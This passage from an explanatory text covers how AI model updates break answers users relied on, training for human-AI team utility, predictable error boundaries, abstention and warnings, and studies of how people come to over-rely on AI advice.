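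L + λ × D,

where D equals L on cases that the old model got right and zero on all others. With λ = 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts double. Raising λ makes the update more compatible but eventually less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that the first gains in compatibility usually cost little accuracy and the later ones more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, which worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its confidence less reliable.

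The compatibility score can be high even when a program's errors fall exactly where the doctor has stopped checking, as in Bansal and colleagues' example. The new program is right 98% of the time, so it errs on at most 2% of patients and scores at least 0.979 against the program that is right 95% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with a particular user's mental model, which counts only the cases where that user trusts the AI. They note that a developer with many users can rarely track what each one believes.

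### Updates to language models

Language models show the same problem. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of several models after training each for particular tasks. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2, both released in 2023, left accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding almost unchanged at 73%, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses the same kind of regression in models that developers train further to match people's preferences.

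Echterhoff and colleagues reduced these losses by training a small set of extra weights for the new model. The adjusted model learns to match the new version's probabilities where it predicts the right token, and the old version's where it predicts a wrong one. This cut the share of answers that went from right to wrong by 41%, to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose to 80%, which would reduce such losses anyway, but errors of all kinds fell by only about a quarter. The method helped little when the new version was already much more accurate than the old one, and for one such pair the losses rose slightly.

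They also argue that when a new model gets something wrong, it should make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have found ways to cope with it. This matters most when the wrong answer is still useful. For example, a user who knows that a program always writes dates in the American order can swap the day and the month. If she would only discard the answer, a consistent mistake doesn't help her.

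More recent models still lose some right answers when they are updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of small open models, released between 2023 and 2025, on multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. They looked for a signal that shows which answers an update has broken, and found that none was best for every task or update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier maths, while measures of how much the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often on harder maths and code.

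Even the good signals are hard to use. Among general multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 at identifying the ones the new model got wrong, where 0.5 is guessing. But a developer usually doesn't know which of the old answers were right, and across all the questions the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three cases they discuss, with a gain of 1.8 percentage points, or three problems, on a test of 164 programming problems. They had also chosen the signal after seeing the results.

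Developers can't warn users about the answers an update has broken without knowing which ones it broke. Giving users a fixed set of their own typical questions to run after each update would be more practical, so they can see which answers have changed.

### Training for the team's result

A developer can train the AI for the way people will use it instead of preserving what users know. Bansal and colleagues tried this in 2021. They assumed that the AI shows its confidence with each answer, and that the user accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough and otherwise solves the case herself. The AI's accuracy on the cases she solves herself then doesn't matter, so the developer should give it up if that improves the answers she accepts.

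In Bansal and colleagues' main experiments, a right decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and the user loses 0.5 for solving a case herself. She always solves cases correctly, so she scores 0.5 when she does the work and should accept the AI's answer if its confidence is at least 75%. The researchers first trained each model in the standard way, then trained it again to maximise expected team utility, which is the user's average score if the model's probabilities are correct. They had to start from a trained model because an untrained one is unsure about almost everything. After small changes to an untrained model, the user would still solve every case herself, so expected utility wouldn't change and training would make no progress.

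The table shows how the results changed for the simpler of the two types of model. Actual utility depends only on whether the accepted answers were right.

| Data | Change in AI accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in actual utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example for this purpose | −16.5 points | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Standard artificial test ("moons") | −2.0 points | +0.079 | −0.006 |
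| Deaths in hospital | −0.4 points | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| German loans | −1.5 points | 0 | −0.019 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | −24.7 points | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| Reoffending | −17.0 points | +0.015 | −0.020 |

The invented example shows that a less accurate AI can make a better team. But actual utility fell on all four real datasets, with both the simpler and the more complex model.

Expected utility can rise without the user earning more. Suppose an AI is 80% confident in a correct answer. The user accepts it and earns 1, but the expected utility is only 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If training raises the confidence to 99%, the expected utility rises to 0.98, but she still earns 1. On the credit data, the new model had low confidence in every case, so the user had to do all the work herself and earned 0.5. The new model's expected utility was slightly higher than the standard model's, but she would have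 earned more with the standard model (0.575).

To check whether a poor training procedure caused the mismatch, Bansal and colleagues simplified each task to two features and searched exhaustively through possible models. The mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the highest actual utility, they found models that did better on new data in four of the six tasks, but the gains on the real datasets were at most 0.007. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people would follow the assumed rule.

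### Training for simple errors

None of these methods is designed directly for parsimony or low stochasticity. The compatibility loss preserves the old error boundary whether or not it is simple, and training for team utility changes when the AI is confident. In 2019 Bansal and colleagues called for methods to ensure both properties, and they described their 2021 work as a first step. They also mention a technique that trains a neural network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. This simplifies the network's decisions, but its errors can still be complicated, as they are for the program that predicts readmission for everyone over seventy.

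A more direct method might repeatedly fit a short rule to the model's errors, using only features that users can see, and then penalise errors outside the rule more heavily. The developer would have to be careful about rewarding a cleaner boundary, because a model that is wrong about half of the small circles could get one by becoming wrong about all of them. With Marvin's payoffs, the user should override the model on small circles in either case, so the only possible benefit of the extra errors is a rule that is easier to notice. Removing errors outside the rule helps her much more, because those are the errors she accepts.

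The two goals can also conflict. Bansal and colleagues warn that making an error boundary more parsimonious might make it more stochastic. Compare two AIs that are both right 85% of the time:

- One always fails on red squares and on small circles, each 7.5% of objects, and nowhere else. A user who knows both parts of the rule earns 3.4 cents a round, and one who knows only about red squares earns 2.2.
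- The other always fails on red squares, now 10% of objects, and makes another five errors per 100 rounds at random. A user who knows about red squares earns 2.6 cents.

If everyone learns about red squares, the AI with the longer rule is better on average once more than a third of users also learn about small circles. Random errors may also stop people from noticing the red squares, as happened with two-sided errors in the Marvin game. That would be another disadvantage of the AI with the shorter rule. Bansal and colleagues add that users can cope with a somewhat more complex boundary if the software keeps a running summary of the errors they have seen.

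Developers can reduce one kind of randomness without retraining by making a language model give the same answer every time. This makes errors repeatable without making them describable. Sheng and Lu always chose the most probable token and still found no general way to tell which answers an update had made wrong. Repeatable errors are easier for a developer to study and fix, but a user can no longer detect some of them by asking the same question twice.

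### Why not fix the errors instead?

If a developer knows exactly where Model B fails, it seems odd to leave users to discover it. For a task with two possible answers, she could make B always right by reversing its answer in the region where it fails. If there are more answers, she can have the software send every case in that region to a person. The team then earns 3.4 cents a round from the first day, because users don't have to learn or remember where B fails. So regular errors may be even more useful to developers than to users.

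If developers gradually remove the regular errors and leave the irregular ones, users of a mature system may find little to learn, however good they are at finding rules. GPT-4o had fewer teachable failure patterns on school maths than its predecessor, which is consistent with this, but a lower error rate could also explain it.

Some regular errors will still reach users. A program may fail on patients who skip their medication, which the doctor knows about but which isn't recorded in the program's data. A hospital that bought the program may be unable to change it, and in that case the best available fix is a card on the wall describing the errors. Retraining a model to fix errors on some inputs may also cause errors on others. In these situations, users benefit from errors they can predict, and a slightly less accurate model may be the right choice.

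### Abstention and warnings

An AI can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, so that people don't need to learn its error boundary. In research on "learning to defer", developers train a model to pass such cases to a person. The software makes this choice, unlike in an override. Users may still form beliefs about the answers it does give.

Suppose Model A abstains on the 20 cases in 100 where its confidence is lowest, and these include seven of its ten errors. The user presses Compute for those 20 and accepts the rest, of which 77 are right and three are wrong. She earns (77 × 4 − 3 × 16) / 100 = 2.6 cents a round, compared with 2.0 without abstention. To match that with Model B, she would have to catch 67% of its errors instead of 42%. A developer considering giving up accuracy should therefore first find out how many of the more accurate model's errors fall among its low-confidence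 cases.

In this example, abstention also withholds 13 right answers from the user. With Marvin's payoffs, it is worthwhile only when an answer is more than 20% likely to be wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats the loss of right answers as a backward compatibility problem. Its method leaves a trained model's answers unchanged and only decides when to withhold them, using a threshold set by how many right answers are lost on held-out images. Abstention also can't catch mistakes that the model makes with full confidence, including those that depend on information it doesn't have.

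A warning leaves the choice to the user. If Model A flags the same 20 cases, its errors follow a simple rule based only on whether the warning is on, however complicated their causes are. The rule is noisy, since 35% of the flagged answers are wrong and about 4% of the others are too. But the user doesn't have to find the rule among dozens of features, and the developer can tell her what the warning means.

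Some evidence suggests that such cues help. In experiments that Bansal describes, people judged reviews of beer and books or answered questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people per condition. When the AI showed its confidence, people working with it did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. On two of the three tasks, explaining only the AI's top answer made people do worse when that answer was wrong.

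More information can also make people follow an AI without helping them tell when it is right. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI judged each car from its photographs, its specifications, and both together, and it judged 75% of the cars correctly. Some people saw only its overall answer. Others also saw the separate judgements, a written explanation, or both.

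| | Overall answer only | Separate judgements and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with more information made more correct decisions because they followed the AI more often, and it was usually right. They were hardly better at choosing when to follow it. The share of wrong answers people overrode exceeded the share of right answers they overrode by 12 percentage points when they had only the overall answer, and by 13 when they had all the information. Anyone who accepted every answer would have been right 75% of the time, which is higher than the average for any group.

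Seeing the separate judgements changed people's behaviour only when the judgements agreed. When the judgements based on the photographs and the specifications agreed, people who saw them overrode 25% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who didn't. But both judgements came from the same language model, and Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the judgements agreed. People therefore treated agreement as confirmation even though it didn't make the AI more likely to be right.

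That design shows that a cue can persuade people without informing them, but it can't show how they would use a cue that does predict errors. Participants also never learned the correct answers, so they couldn't discover that agreement was uninformative. Mishra and colleagues cite other studies in which people got better at telling right advice from wrong when they saw how likely the AI was to be correct or how uncertain it was. Before adding a cue, a developer can use past cases to check whether the AI is wrong more often when the cue appears. If it isn't, showing the cue may only make users more trusting.
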